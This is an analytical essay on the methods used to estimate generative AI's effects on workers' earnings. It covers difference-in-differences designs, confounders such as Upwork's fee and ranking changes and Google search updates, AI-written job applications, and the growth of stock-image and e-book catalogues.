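*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) applies synthetic difference-in-differences to American occupations from 2010 to August 2025. The method weights comparison occupations so that their earlier path matches that of an exposed occupation. It also gives the most weight to the earlier months that best predict how the comparison occupations fared later. It then runs the usual difference-in-differences regression on the weighted data.

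The weights changed the conclusion for unemployment. An ordinary difference-in-differences estimated that exposure had raised unemployment by 1.2 percentage points, but the two groups' unemployment rates had clearly been following different trends before ChatGPT. With the weights, the estimate fell to 0.2 points. The estimated gain in weekly earnings hardly changed, falling from $95 to $89 in 2010 prices.

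The reasoning behind the method also shows its limit. Suppose income without AI follows

Y_it(0) = α_i + δ_t + γ_i v_t + ε_it

where v_t is some force that affects everybody, such as the interest rate, and γ_i is how strongly it affects occupation i. Ordinary fixed effects can't absorb the product γ_i v_t. A synthetic control can, if its weights give the mix the same average γ as the affected group. The weights can find that mix only from how occupations reacted when v_t moved before the release. If interest rates barely changed in those years, occupations with very different sensitivities would have followed the same path, and the method couldn't tell them apart.

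### Why a simultaneous shock passes

These pre-release checks cannot detect a shock that begins when AI is released, or later but before the data end, because it doesn't affect the earlier data. If a platform had started charging clients more for writing jobs in December 2022, the earlier coefficients would still be flat, tests using false release dates would show no effect, and a synthetic control could match writers' past outcomes perfectly.

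A change in how the survey records high pay may have affected the earnings result by Chen and colleagues. Before April 2024, the survey recorded any weekly pay above $2,884 as $2,884. Since then, it has assigned the highest earners the average pay of the top 3%. Exposed occupations pay more, so more of their workers would have been above the old limit. If 5% of workers in those occupations were affected and the recorded pay of each rose by $1,500, average recorded pay would rise by $75 a week before adjusting for inflation, even if nobody earned more. Chen and colleagues mention the new rule but describe no correction for it, and they report that earnings in exposed occupations rose sharply in 2024 and 2025. Repeating the analysis with data only through March 2024 would be a simple test of whether the new rule affected the result.

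A researcher who suspects that a particular shock coincided with the arrival of generative AI needs a group affected by the shock but not by AI, or the reverse. If the shock was a fee on all writing jobs, the group could be poets who write for weddings, provided their clients had not started using ChatGPT. Finding such a group requires knowledge of the market, which general tests cannot provide.

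### How wrong the assumption can be

Rambachan and Roth replace the question of whether trends are parallel with a limit on how far apart they may be. Let δ_t be the difference in trends that has built up by period t, starting from zero in the last period before the release. Their main restriction is

|δ_t+1 − δ_t| ≤ M × (largest change in δ between consecutive earlier periods)

Each later departure from parallel trends may be at most M times the largest one before the release. M = 0 is the ordinary assumption of parallel trends. M = 1 allows departures as large as the largest earlier one, which Rambachan and Roth consider a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the release as after it.

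In a hypothetical study with no sampling error, writers' income is 5% below the level that parallel trends would predict in each of the first three periods after the release. The largest departure from parallel trends before the release was 2 percentage points. With M = 1, the trends can differ by up to 2 points after one period, so AI's effect lies between −7% and −3%. But the limit applies separately to each new period, so the difference can grow to as much as 6 points after three periods.

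| Periods after release | M = 0.5 | M = 1 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6% to −4% | −7% to −3% | −9% to −1% |
| 2 | −7% to −3% | −9% to −1% | −13% to +3% |
| 3 | −8% to −2% | −11% to +1% | −17% to +7% |

The conclusion that AI reduced income holds after one period if M is no more than 2.5, but after three periods only if M is below about 0.83. If the end of the pandemic boom was three times as disruptive as anything in the earlier data (M = 3), the method does not support the conclusion for either period. The method gives the widest ranges for long-run effects, which matter most to workers.

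With real data, the ranges also have to include sampling error. Roth and colleagues point out that the ranges have an advantage over the usual test, because more uncertainty about earlier trends tends to widen them but makes that test easier to pass.

The choice of restriction matters as much as the choice of M. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) notes that researchers could use the average earlier departure instead of the largest. If that average were 1 percentage point in the example, the range after three periods with M = 1 would be −8% to −2%, which would again exclude zero.

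For slow changes, such as a long decline in demand for print journalism, Rambachan and Roth suggest limiting how much the slope of the difference between the groups can change. If writers had already been losing 1 point a quarter relative to editors, that trend would account for 3 of the 5 points after three quarters, leaving a 2% loss attributed to AI. If the slope could also change by half a point each quarter, the estimated effect of AI would range from −5% to +1%.

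Bounds based on the past fail when the past is uninformative. If the groups moved exactly together before the release, the largest earlier departure is zero, and so is any multiple of it. The method then allows for no bias, even though trends may diverge afterwards, as *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) points out. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) therefore prefers a fixed limit that the researcher chooses, such as 4 points. This avoids false precision, but the researcher has to justify the limit.

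### When everyone has some exposure

Studies that use an exposure score need a stronger assumption, because groups may respond differently to the same exposure. In the earlier example, that accounted for $40 of the $60 gap between translators' and bookkeepers' losses. Callaway and colleagues show in general that the gap between a group with high exposure h and one with low exposure l consists of

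(effect on group h of moving from l to h) + (effect of l on group h − effect of l on group l)

The second bracket is a bias, the $40 in the example. It disappears under strong parallel trends, the assumption that the average income change among workers at each level of exposure matches the average change all exposed workers would have had at that level. Bookkeepers' income changes must therefore be a good guide to how translators' incomes would have changed with a bookkeeper's exposure. Flat event-study estimates from before the release can't support this assumption, because nobody was exposed then.

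Comparing each exposed group only with unexposed workers avoids the stronger assumption. It gives the total effect for translators and bookkeepers separately, but not the effect of an extra unit of exposure on either. Suitable unexposed workers are hard to find because occupations with an exposure score of zero are mostly manual, and roofers' incomes might not have moved like translators' even without AI.

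Most studies run the standard regression on the score instead. Callaway and colleagues show that this in effect compares people with above-average exposure to people with below-average exposure, giving the most weight to those furthest from the average. Bookkeepers may therefore be in the comparison group even though AI affects them too. The choice of method can change the estimate considerably. In their reanalysis of a 1983 reform that removed a labour subsidy for American hospitals, a direct comparison with unaffected hospitals gave an estimated 18% rise in the use of capital relative to labour, 50% larger than the comparable estimate from the standard regression.

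### Many workers in few occupations

Even if trends are parallel on average, chance can separate two occupations in a particular year, and standard errors often understate how easily. Suppose annual income in any occupation randomly rises or falls by about 4% relative to others, while an individual writer's income varies by a further 50%. With 10,000 writers, the individual variation averages out to 0.5%, but the 4% affects all of them at once, so including more writers wouldn't reduce it. A change of at least 4% in either direction would happen by chance in about one year out of three. A calculation that treats writers as independent would give a standard error of only 0.5 points, making a 4% fall look like overwhelming evidence of an effect.

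Clustering by occupation is meant to solve this, but it fails when only a few occupations are treated. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated 100 comparison units and between one and five treated ones, with no true effect. A test that should report a false effect 5% of the time did so 15% of the time with five treated units, 35% with two and 84% with one. With a single treated occupation, the regression fits that occupation's result exactly, so the usual formula estimates its random variation as zero. Adding comparison occupations doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on the number of treated occupations, not their share of the total.

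The alternatives also need assumptions. A researcher can estimate the random variation from the comparison occupations if writers' income is about as volatile as theirs, or from writers' own past if that volatility hasn't changed. She can also shuffle the exposure scores, as Siddiq and Zhang did.

The answer depends on which shuffles seem reasonable. When Meng and Chen reassigned exposure among all industries, only 0.2% of the shuffles produced a triple difference as large as the real one, compared with 12.1% when they reassigned it only within broad sectors. Shocks to whole sectors, such as finance or information, could therefore have produced much of the apparent precision, although Meng and Chen caution that the gap between the two percentages doesn't measure how much of the fall such shocks explain.

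More cautious standard errors also make real effects harder to detect. In a second analysis, Meng and Chen compared occupations using a monthly household survey and found that young workers' relative employment in exposed occupations had fallen by only about 2% by mid-2025. For that period, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was about 11% or larger, so it could easily have missed a 5% loss.

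## Changes on the platforms themselves

A freelance platform can cause a shock that checks on earlier data can't detect. Upwork sets the share of freelancers' pay it keeps, the price of bidding for a job and how freelancers rank in search results. Month effects absorb a change that is equal for everybody, but not one that falls mainly on small contracts. If writers do more small jobs than video editors, such a change makes the two groups' incomes diverge, and a researcher can mistake the gap for an effect of ChatGPT.

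### Upwork's switch to a flat fee

Until 3 May 2023, Upwork's fee depended on how much a freelancer had already billed the same client. The company kept 20% of the first $500, 10% of the amount between $500 and $10,000, and 5% of anything above that, according to TechWombat's *Upwork Scraps Sliding Fee Structure, Reenacts 10% Flat Fee for All Freelancers*. It then replaced this scale with a flat 10%. On 26 April 2023, it also began charging clients up to $4.95 per contract, as its community manager Stan G (2023) wrote in *Announcing new, simpler fees on Upwork*.

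The table shows what a freelancer keeps from a new client under each system.

| Total billed to one client | Take-home, sliding fee | Take-home, flat fee | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $320 | $360 | +12.5% |
| $1,000 | $850 | $900 | +5.9% |
| $11,000 | $9,900 | $9,900 | 0% |
| $30,000 | $27,950 | $27,000 | −3.4% |

Freelancers lost the most, 5.3%, on additional work for a client who had already paid them more than $10,000, because they now kept $90 of every $100 instead of $95. Upwork let contracts that already qualified for the 5% rate keep it until the end of 2023. Freelancers with small contracts therefore gained in May 2023, while many with large contracts did not lose income until January 2024.

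Suppose a writer has only small clients, a web developer has only clients above $10,000, and each bills $1,000 a month. AI then cuts the writer's billings to $900 and leaves the developer's unchanged. The writer's take-home pay still rises from $800 to $810, because the platform's fee on her work falls from 20% to 10%. The developer's take-home pay falls from $950 to $900 once the old 5% rate expires and the fee rises to 10%. A study of take-home pay would find that the writer's pay had improved by about 6.5 percentage points relative to the developer's, even though AI had reduced her billings by 10%.

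Hui and colleagues avoid most of this problem because their data end in April 2023. They took earnings from Upwork profiles, which show pay before the fee is deducted, according to Upwork's current help page, *When do I pay a Freelancer Service Fee*. If this was also true in 2023, their figures are gross pay. But Upwork announced the flat fee on 16 March, so freelancers had a reason to put off small jobs until May during the last six weeks of the study. If writers did so more than other freelancers, the estimated loss is slightly too large.

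The later studies span the fee change, but most of their results don't measure take-home pay. Demirci and colleagues count postings up to July 2023, and Siddiq and Zhang count contracts up to March 2026. Liu and colleagues use data up to August 2023 from a platform that *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) identifies as Upwork. The fee change doesn't mechanically alter their figure for the value of contracts if it records what clients paid. Their separate estimate of freelancers' monthly income would combine the effects of the fee change and AI if it records what freelancers received. The same applies to the earnings that Qiao, Rui and Xiong tracked until October 2023, if those came from Upwork.

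The fee change can also affect gross pay, because freelancers adjust their prices. A writer who wants to keep $80 from a small job had to charge $100 under the old fee but needs to charge only $88.89 under the new one. If competition forces her to pass on the whole saving, her gross earnings fall by 11% while her take-home pay stays the same. The number of contracts can also change, because the $4.95 charge adds about 10% to the cost of a $50 contract and 0.1% to that of a $5,000 one, which gives clients a reason to combine small jobs. Upwork expected the flat fee to increase demand, according to notes on its earnings call in Investment Wiki's *Upwork:Quarterly Results/2023 Q1*.

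GigRadar reports that on 1 May 2025 Upwork replaced its flat 10% fee with one of 0% to 15%, set for each contract. HackerNoon's *Upwork Fees Are Basically Vibes Now* links the rate to client demand. If Upwork charges more where freelancers outnumber jobs, and AI has reduced the number of writing jobs, then the higher fee for writers is partly a consequence of AI. The 2025 fee may therefore be a mediator of AI's effect on income, unlike the 2023 fee, which was a confounder.

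### Bidding, ranking and account rules

Freelancers on Upwork pay for bids with tokens called Connects. In 2023 the company raised the number of Connects required per bid and began selling advertising to freelancers, according to its annual report for that year. Clients' total spending stayed at about $4.1 billion, but the company's share of spending in its main marketplace rose from 13.8% to 15.4%. Nearly all of that marketplace's revenue growth therefore came from the increase in Upwork's share.

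A higher price per bid most affects freelancers who do small jobs. If each bid costs $1 more and a freelancer sends 20 bids for every job she wins, she spends an extra $20 per job, which is 20% of the price of a $100 article but 1% of the price of a $2,000 website. Her profile still shows $100 for the article, so a study of gross earnings misses the loss. She may also bid less often, and a researcher who counts bids could mistake this for writers leaving because of AI.

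Advertising and ranking redistribute work among freelancers. Upwork says that a successfully boosted proposal, for which the freelancer pays extra, raises her chance of getting hired by about 20%. If the number of jobs stays the same, other freelancers get fewer of them. Upwork also uses machine learning to rank proposals and to balance supply and demand, according to its annual report, which doesn't include a dated list of changes to the ranking. If a new version sent more writing jobs to newcomers, a study that follows established writers would record a loss even if clients bought as much writing as before.

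Freelancers can't easily tell these causes apart. In the discussion below the fee announcement, one long-standing user wrote that her invitations had almost disappeared since the previous summer, before ChatGPT was released, and blamed Upwork's changes. Another user replied that the causes were the weak economy and generative AI.

The mix of clients also changed in 2023. Upwork cut its marketing and advertising costs by $39.1 million, yet it ended the year with 5% more active clients, and spending per active client fell by 4%. Spending per client may have fallen because new clients begin with small projects. If new clients also buy a different mix of services than established clients do, their arrival changes the demand for each category even if AI has no effect.

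Account rules can change the income researchers see without changing what anybody earns. From 10 September 2025, Upwork more strictly enforced its ban on contact outside the platform before a contract, according to Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS*. If this keeps more deals on the platform, recorded income rises even if actual income does not. Privacy settings can instead make recorded income too low. Upwork's *How to control what earnings show on your profile* explains that freelancers on a paid plan can hide their contract rates and billings, which become public again if they return to the free plan. Researchers would then see the earnings of a writer who loses her clients and cancels the plan, but not those of a successful writer who keeps paying and hides hers.

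### When Google changes its search results

Demand for work on the platforms also depends on other companies' decisions. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Google began lowering the ranking of pages written mainly to attract search traffic. Website owners often buy such articles from freelancers. If they ordered fewer after the update, writers lost work for a reason that was unrelated to chatbots and barely affected video editors.

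Suppose Google's update cut writers' income by 6% from September 2022, and ChatGPT had no effect. Hui and colleagues' data start in January 2022, so three of the eleven months before ChatGPT's release would already include the lower income. Comparing average income before and after the release would show a loss of about 4.4%, all of it caused by the update.

An event study would reveal a sudden fall like this, because the gap would open in September instead of December. It would help much less if site owners waited until their traffic dropped and then cut their budgets over the winter. The date makes the update a plausible confounder, but it is not evidence that writers lost income. A researcher could test for that by comparing search-driven articles with speeches or grant applications, which don't depend on Google traffic. If only the articles declined between September and November 2022,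 that would point to the update. The test would not be useful after November, because ChatGPT may also be better at writing routine articles than speeches.

Google's influence continued after 2022. In 2026, Upwork's management said the company was getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google's results page. That loss would most affect whichever categories rely on first-time buyers.

### AI-written job posts and applications

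AI can reduce freelancers' income without doing any of their work, by changing how clients and freelancers find each other. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) provides the clearest evidence, from a randomised experiment on a large platform. In June and July 2023, the platform offered some new employers a first draft of their job post written by a language model, while the others wrote their own. The experiment covered 181,962 employers, and 75% of the job posts in the treated group began with the AI draft.

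Employers who received the offer were 20% more likely to publish a post, but 18% less likely to hire anyone from their first post. The two effects almost cancel out (1.20 × 0.82 = 0.98), and the share of employers who hired somebody did not differ between the two groups. Freelancers nevertheless sent 106,565 more applications to the treated group's posts. In a later version, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), Wiles and Horton estimate that the loss to job seekers was six times the value of the time employers saved.

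A detailed job post used to show that an employer was serious, but Wiles told MIT Sloan that "AI breaks this relationship". This weakens every study that counts posts, because a post from late 2023 may represent less work than one from 2022. If writing posts fall by 21% but AI drafts have added 10% to their number, posts from clients who would have written one without AI have fallen by 28%. A difference-in-differences estimate removes this inflation only if it is equal in the affected and comparison categories.

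Job applications have similarly become less informative. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely applications for programming jobs on Freelancer.com, a rival of Upwork, addressed the job description. Before language models became common, tailoring an application by one standard deviation more improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring took effort, and that effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. After language models became common, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the job would be completed.

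Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on freelancers by building a model of the market before language models and then removing written applications from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5% and the share of posts that led to a hire fell by 1.5%, which together imply about 6.4% less total pay. Able freelancers tend to charge more, and without a way to show their ability they lose work to cheaper competitors.

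A change to the same platform seems to have had milder effects. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes applications for them. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) followed 5.8 million applications in two job categories from January to September 2023. After the launch, the link between a tailored application and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, while the link between reputation and a reply grew 22% stronger. Even among applications written without the tool, the link between tailoring and a reply weakened by 36%. But they found no change in the total number of hires or in wages.

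The two results are compatible. Galdin and Silbert simulate the complete loss of written signals, whereas freelancers used the button for only about 17% of bids. Freelancers could also use ChatGPT before the button was introduced, so some of the damage may have happened earlier. Five months may be too short for employers' new habits to affect wages. The 5% fall is therefore best read as an estimate of the effect of losing written signals completely in that market, and there is no sign that this had happened by September 2023.

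AI can make good applicants harder or easier to recognise. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. On average, access to ChatGPT made employers' and investors' judgements of expertise 4% to 9% less accurate, because it made strong and weak pitches more alike. Among candidates and entrepreneurs from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more than non-experts, and the judgements became more accurate. Many online freelancers come from such countries, so the average result may not hold for them.

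Losses from poorer matching count as effects of AI because they would not have occurred without it. That includes losses from a platform's own AI tool, even though the platform chose the launch date. But these losses don't show that AI replaced anyone. A copywriter may lose a job to a weaker copywriter because a chatbot wrote both applications, while the client still pays a human to write the text. A paid trial task could help her by showing the client who writes better, but it wouldn't bring back clients who now use ChatGPT.

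A difference-in-differences estimate excludes any part of these losses that is equal across categories. But writers may suffer more than most, because their applications are also samples of their work.

### Change logs, other platforms and triple differences

The simplest safeguard is a dated list of everything a platform changed. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and Upwork announced its new fee two days later, so anyone studying GPT-4's effect on Upwork has to separate the two events. A researcher can end the data before a change, or check whether the estimate jumps on that date. Both methods assume that the list is complete and that people didn't react early. Fee changes are easy to date because Upwork has to tell its users about them. Ranking changes are much harder to date, and only the platform could supply a full record.

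Comparing the same occupations on two platforms can reveal an unannounced change to one of them. If writers' income falls by 12% relative to editors' on Upwork and by 8% on Freelancer.com, something specific to one platform probably explains the four-point difference. The comparison assumes that AI affects writers equally on both platforms, that the two didn't change their rules together, and that few freelancers moved between them. These assumptions may not hold, since both companies launched AI writing tools in 2023 and a fee rise on one platform can lead freelancers to compete for work on the other.

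A triple difference like Meng and Chen's, with contract size in place of age, can remove the effects of both a platform change and a slump in one occupation. In the invented example below, the figures are percentage changes in take-home pay, and the effects are additive for simplicity.

| Cause | Writers, small contracts | Writers, large contracts | Editors, small contracts | Editors, large contracts |
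|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fee | +12 | −5 | +12 | −5 |
| Slump in writing | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| AI | −15 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −7 | −14 | +12 | −5 |

If the writers in a study mostly had small contracts and the editors large ones, an ordinary difference-in-differences would compare −7 with −5 and find almost no loss. The triple difference first compares small with large contracts within each occupation, which gives +7 for writers and +17 for editors. Subtracting the editors' figure from the writers' leaves −10. This removes the effect of the fee, which was the same for both occupations, and the effect of the slump, which was the same for writers' small and large contracts.

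As a regression, with o for occupation, s for contract size and t for month, this is

Y_ost = β(Post_t × Writer_o × Small_s) + α_os + γ_ot + λ_st + ε_ost

The term γ_ot absorbs monthly changes that affect a whole occupation, and λ_st absorbs those that affect all contracts of a given size, so β reflects only changes specific to writers' small contracts.

The method assumes that, without AI, the gap between small and large contracts would have changed equally for writers and video editors. A fee that leads clients to combine small writing jobs but not small video jobs would break this assumption. AI would also break it if it cut the price of some articles from $600 to $300, moving them from the large-contract group to the small one. Grouping clients by what they spent before ChatGPT avoids the second problem.

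In the example, AI cut pay by 15% on writers' small contracts and by 5% on their large ones. The triple difference of −10 percentage points measures only the gap between these two effects, so it equals the full effect on small contracts only if AI had no effect on large ones. It is also less precise. If the four changes are independent and equally uncertain, its standard error is about 41% larger than that of a difference-in-differences based on two of them.

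## Growing catalogues and the income of creative workers

An illustrator who sells through a stock-image site competes with every picture uploaded there, whereas on Upwork she competes for one job at a time. Musicians and self-published authors are in a similar position to the stock illustrator. Catalogues of images, music and books were already growing before generative AI, which made some of them grow faster.

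### Sharing the same money among more works

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) describes how one large stock-image marketplace pays its artists. Buyers subscribe monthly for a set number of images, and the artist gets 33% of the net price per image. If a $30 plan covers ten images, each image a buyer uses earns its artist about $1. New uploads bring in no extra money unless they attract subscribers or lead existing ones to use more images.

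Music streaming services mostly divide a share of their revenue according to the number of plays. Amazon's e-book subscription, Kindle Unlimited, pays authors from a monthly fund according to the pages people read. E-books sold one at a time have no formal pool, but readers' money and time are limited in much the same way. In each case,

average income per work = R / N

where R is the total paid to creators and N is the number of works. If R stays the same, a photographer with average pictures has to expand her portfolio as fast as the whole catalogue to keep her income.

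As a catalogue grows, average income can exaggerate the damage to creative workers, because a song that nobody plays takes no income from other musicians. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, used detection software on a sample of Amazon e-books and found AI-written text in over 60% of new titles during 2025. These books typically attracted 61% fewer reader ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. If half of all new books contained AI text and each had 39% as many readers as a human-written book, AI books would account for 28% of the reading. That share may be too high, because bestsellers account for much of the reading and AI books were rarer among them.

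The amount that photographers share, R, can also change. CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, reports that Getty Images' revenue from creative stock fell by 4.5% in 2024. Shutterstock's total revenue rose by 7%, partly because it had bought another company and licensed content to AI developers. A company's total revenue is therefore a poor measure of R.

### Falling incomes before ChatGPT

British authors' incomes were falling steeply before ChatGPT existed. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, studies authors who spend at least half their working time writing. After inflation, their median income from writing fell by 42% between the 2006 and 2018 surveys. By the 2022 survey it had fallen by another 38%, from £11,329 to £7,000, CREATe found. ChatGPT can't have caused any of this decline, because that survey ran from February to April 2022 (Creative PEC, *Authors'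 Earnings in the UK*) and asked about the tax years 2019/20 and 2020/21 (The Bookseller).

The first fall averaged about 4.4% a year and the second about 11%. Over the three years after 2022, incomes would have fallen by 13% at the slower rate and 30% at the faster one. If authors' incomes fell by 20% over those years, comparison with the slower trend would suggest that AI had reduced them by 8%, while comparison with the faster one would suggest that AI had raised them by 15%. According to the University of Glasgow's *Future of UK's writing profession is under threat*, the pandemic, Brexit and the cost-of-living crisis had accelerated an existing decline. If those pressures were temporary, the faster trend is a poor basis for estimating later incomes.

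The surveys also have weaknesses. Only 2,759 of about 60,000 authors answered in 2022, and different people may answer each time. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society paid for the surveys but did not control the analysis, according to *UK Authors’ Earnings and Contracts 2022* (2022). The median can also fall a lot while total earnings hardly change, because the top 10% of writers earned about 70% of the total, as CREATe found in 2018. It also falls if many low-earning newcomers start to write, even if no established author earns less.

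Catalogues had been growing over the same years. Reimers and Waldfogel cite earlier research showing that self-publishing had greatly increased the number of books, and that digital distribution had done the same for music. In the stock image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, a typical narrow search term without a brand name gained about 37 new images a month before the marketplace admitted AI images, and only about 24% of those new images sold. The timing is consistent with larger catalogues reducing incomes, but the surveys of authors don't test this.

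### How much of the growth is extra?

A hypothetical image library pays its contributors a total of $10 million a year. Its catalogue grows from 1.0 million works to 2.4 million in the three years after image generators appear. It would have reached 1.8 million at its earlier growth rate.

| | Works | Average income per work |
|---|---|---|
| Before image generators | 1.0 million | $10.00 |
| Three years later, on the earlier trend | 1.8 million | $5.56 |
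| Three years later, actual | 2.4 million | $4.17 |

Income per work falls by 58%, to $4.17. Without the extra growth of the catalogue, it would have fallen by 44%, to $5.56, so the extra growth leaves income per work 25% lower than it would otherwise have been.

Dividing the dollar loss between the two causes gives an answer that depends on the order. Taking the trend first attributes $4.44 of the $5.83 loss to it, or 76%. Taking the extra growth first leaves only 57% for the trend. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

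ln(2.4) = ln(1.8) + ln(2.4/1.8)

0.876 = 0.588 + 0.288

About two thirds of the fall is then due to the trend and one third to the extra growth.

The 1.8 million is an estimate. Suppose the catalogue had doubled from 0.5 to 1.0 million over the previous three years. Adding the same number of works again would have brought it to 1.5 million, and growth beyond that would account for 54% of the fall. Doubling again would have brought it to 2.0 million, and growth beyond that would account for 21%.

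AI may not be responsible for all of the extra growth. The library may also have relaxed its quality checks, or photographers who had lost other work in a weak economy may have uploaded their old pictures.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new English-language e-books on Amazon held steady at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022, then rose to more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. About ten million came out over the six years. At the old rate, the total would have been 7.2 million, so the surge added roughly 2.8 million. Most of the catalogue's growth over that period would have happened without the surge, because even a steady flow of new books makes the catalogue larger every month.

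Results from detection software support the view that AI caused most of the surge. The share of new books with AI text was close to what it would be if AI accounted for every release above the 2022 level. Categories that grew fastest, such as travel, also tended to have more AI text. The surge does not appear in counts of new International Standard Book Numbers (ISBNs), which many self-published authors don't use. The number of new ISBNs fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024.

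### Confounder or mediator

Catalogue growth that would have happened without AI is a confounder if it was faster in the markets most exposed to AI, while growth that consists of AI-made works is a mediator. In the invented library, the existing trend accounts for 0.8 million of the new works, and the other 0.6 million may be part of AI's effect.

Suppose a second library starts out identical but bans AI-made works, and its catalogue grows to 1.8 million works. Its contributors earn $5.56 per work, compared with $4.17 in the library that allows AI. If nothing else differs, the difference-in-differences estimate gives the correct loss of 25%.

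With data on many such libraries, a researcher might add catalogue size as a control:

ln(income per work_lt) = β(Post_t × AI_l) + γ ln(N_lt) + α_l + δ_t + ε_lt

Here l stands for the library, and AI_l equals 1 if it allows AI-made works. When the pool is fixed, income per work depends only on N, so the regression gives γ = −1 and β = 0. AI reduced income by 25%, but the zero β suggests that it had no effect because all of the loss came through the larger catalogue.

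An estimate that controls for catalogue size still includes the income lost when buyers leave. If some buyers also start to generate their own pictures, the first library's pool might shrink to $9 million. Income per work would then drop to $3.75, which is 32.5% below the counterfactual, but the estimate would include only the 10% loss from the departed buyers.

Controlling for catalogue size would be right if the first library had instead acquired 0.6 million old photographs from a bankrupt competitor. A researcher can avoid removing the effect that AI has through catalogue growth by controlling for the growth predicted from pre-AI data, although that prediction may be wrong.

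Removing works labelled as AI-made doesn't solve the problem either. Of the 2.4 million works, 0.9 million might be AI-made and 1.5 million human-made. The counterfactual catalogue, without AI, would have held 1.8 million works, because the photographers who stopped uploading or switched to AI would have kept adding human-made ones.

### A marketplace that allowed AI images in some markets

The marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied came close to providing the comparison between two libraries. In December 2022 it announced that artists could sell AI-made images if they labelled them, starting six months later. It kept AI out of "branded" images, which show real brands or illustrate news, for legal reasons. Prices were the same for all images and did not change with the policy.

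Goldberg and Lam collected about 3.3 million images by 62,124 artists. They treated each of 1,841 narrow search terms as a market. The 395 branded terms, such as "Starbucks", are the comparison group, and the rest, such as "tennis ball", are the affected group. Goldberg (2026) presented the latest estimates in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* in May 2026.

| Change relative to branded markets | All images | Human-made images |
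|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

The number of new images rose by 136% and sales rose by 82%, so sales per image fell by about 23% (1.82 / 2.36 = 0.77). If sales had not grown, sales per image would have fallen by 58%. For human-made images alone, the table implies a fall of about 15%.

Survivorship could also hide the loss. Human-made production fell less than the number of artists, so each remaining artist made about 20% more images on average. Sales per remaining artist hardly changed (0.72 / 0.71 = 1.01). A study of only those who stayed might therefore find no loss of sales, although they had to make more images to achieve the same sales. This calculation is rough because the estimates come from separate regressions and the group of active artists can change from month to month.

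The quality measure here is based on what an image shows. In the 2025 version, a statistical model trained on earlier sales scored new images by how closely they matched the kinds that tend to sell. The small rise in the scores of human-made images suggests that artists with less marketable work were the most likely to leave. Goldberg also found that AI images clustered in similar styles and subjects, while human artists moved into niches.

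In the 2025 estimates, production of human-made images fell by about 25% in larger markets and 13% in smaller ones. Goldberg and Lam still warn that niche markets are particularly at risk, because AI-made production grew faster there. Human-made production also fell less in markets for pictures of people. Such pictures need legal releases, which may be harder to obtain for an AI-made face.

### How large was the loss of sales?

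The data show whether an image had ever sold, not how often or exactly when. An image that would have sold 50 times without AI and now sells twice counts as sold in both cases. Goldberg and Lam argue that this matters little because buyers want pictures that nobody else has used. The study also covers only new images, but a photographer's income comes from her whole portfolio, including pictures she uploaded years before.

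In their main analysis, Goldberg and Lam assume that any image that sells does so in its first month. When they spread sales over later months, their estimate of the growth in total sales for 2025 drops from 48% to 13%, but the estimated loss for human-made images barely changes, from 32% to 34%. A Poisson regression, which can handle months with no sales, puts that loss at 41%. The evidence that human artists sold less is therefore stronger than the evidence that total sales grew sharply.

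Human-made production had already fallen by about 14% in the six months between the announcement and the new policy. Artists may have left because they expected more competition or disliked the decision. But Midjourney and other generators were already available elsewhere, and a buyer could generate an image of a tennis ball more safely than one of a Starbucks logo. The estimates may therefore combine the effect of the marketplace's policy with the effect of image generators in general. Both effects come from AI, but the distinction matters to a marketplace deciding whether to ban AI images.

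Spillovers may also exaggerate the loss of human-made images, if photographers turned from ordinary images to branded ones, where AI images weren't allowed.

To test for spillovers between markets, Goldberg and Lam gave more weight to branded markets whose images look unlike those in the affected market, since artists and buyers are less likely to switch between them. The estimated loss of human-made images shrank from 20% to 13%, and the loss of human artists from 22% to 17%. The loss of sales of human-made images seems to have shrunk from 32% to 15%, although the column headings in that table are out of order. Goldberg and Lam consider these results consistent with their main ones, but spillovers could account for about a third of the original estimate for images and about half of the one for sales.

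Even that reading is uncertain, because the paper's formula seems to do the opposite of what Goldberg and Lam describe. It gives more weight to markets with a higher cosine, which they use elsewhere to measure similarity. Unless this is a misprint, the test gave the most weight to the most similar branded markets, where spillovers are most likely.

### More orders for anime characters

A different kind of market seems to have grown enough to raise total revenue. The American company NovelAI launched an image generator for anime-style art on 3 October 2022, and hackers leaked the model three days later. The model spread quickly in China, where few people had been able to use foreign image generators. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong studied 197,068 orders on Mihuashi, a Chinese website where clients commission artists, in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023).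 They compared orders for full-body anime characters with orders for wallpapers, which they thought the model was unlikely to affect.

Zhang and colleagues report that prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These figures are changes in logarithms. If they were percentage changes, the fall in prices and rise in orders would have reduced revenue by 20%. Converted to percentages, prices fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%.

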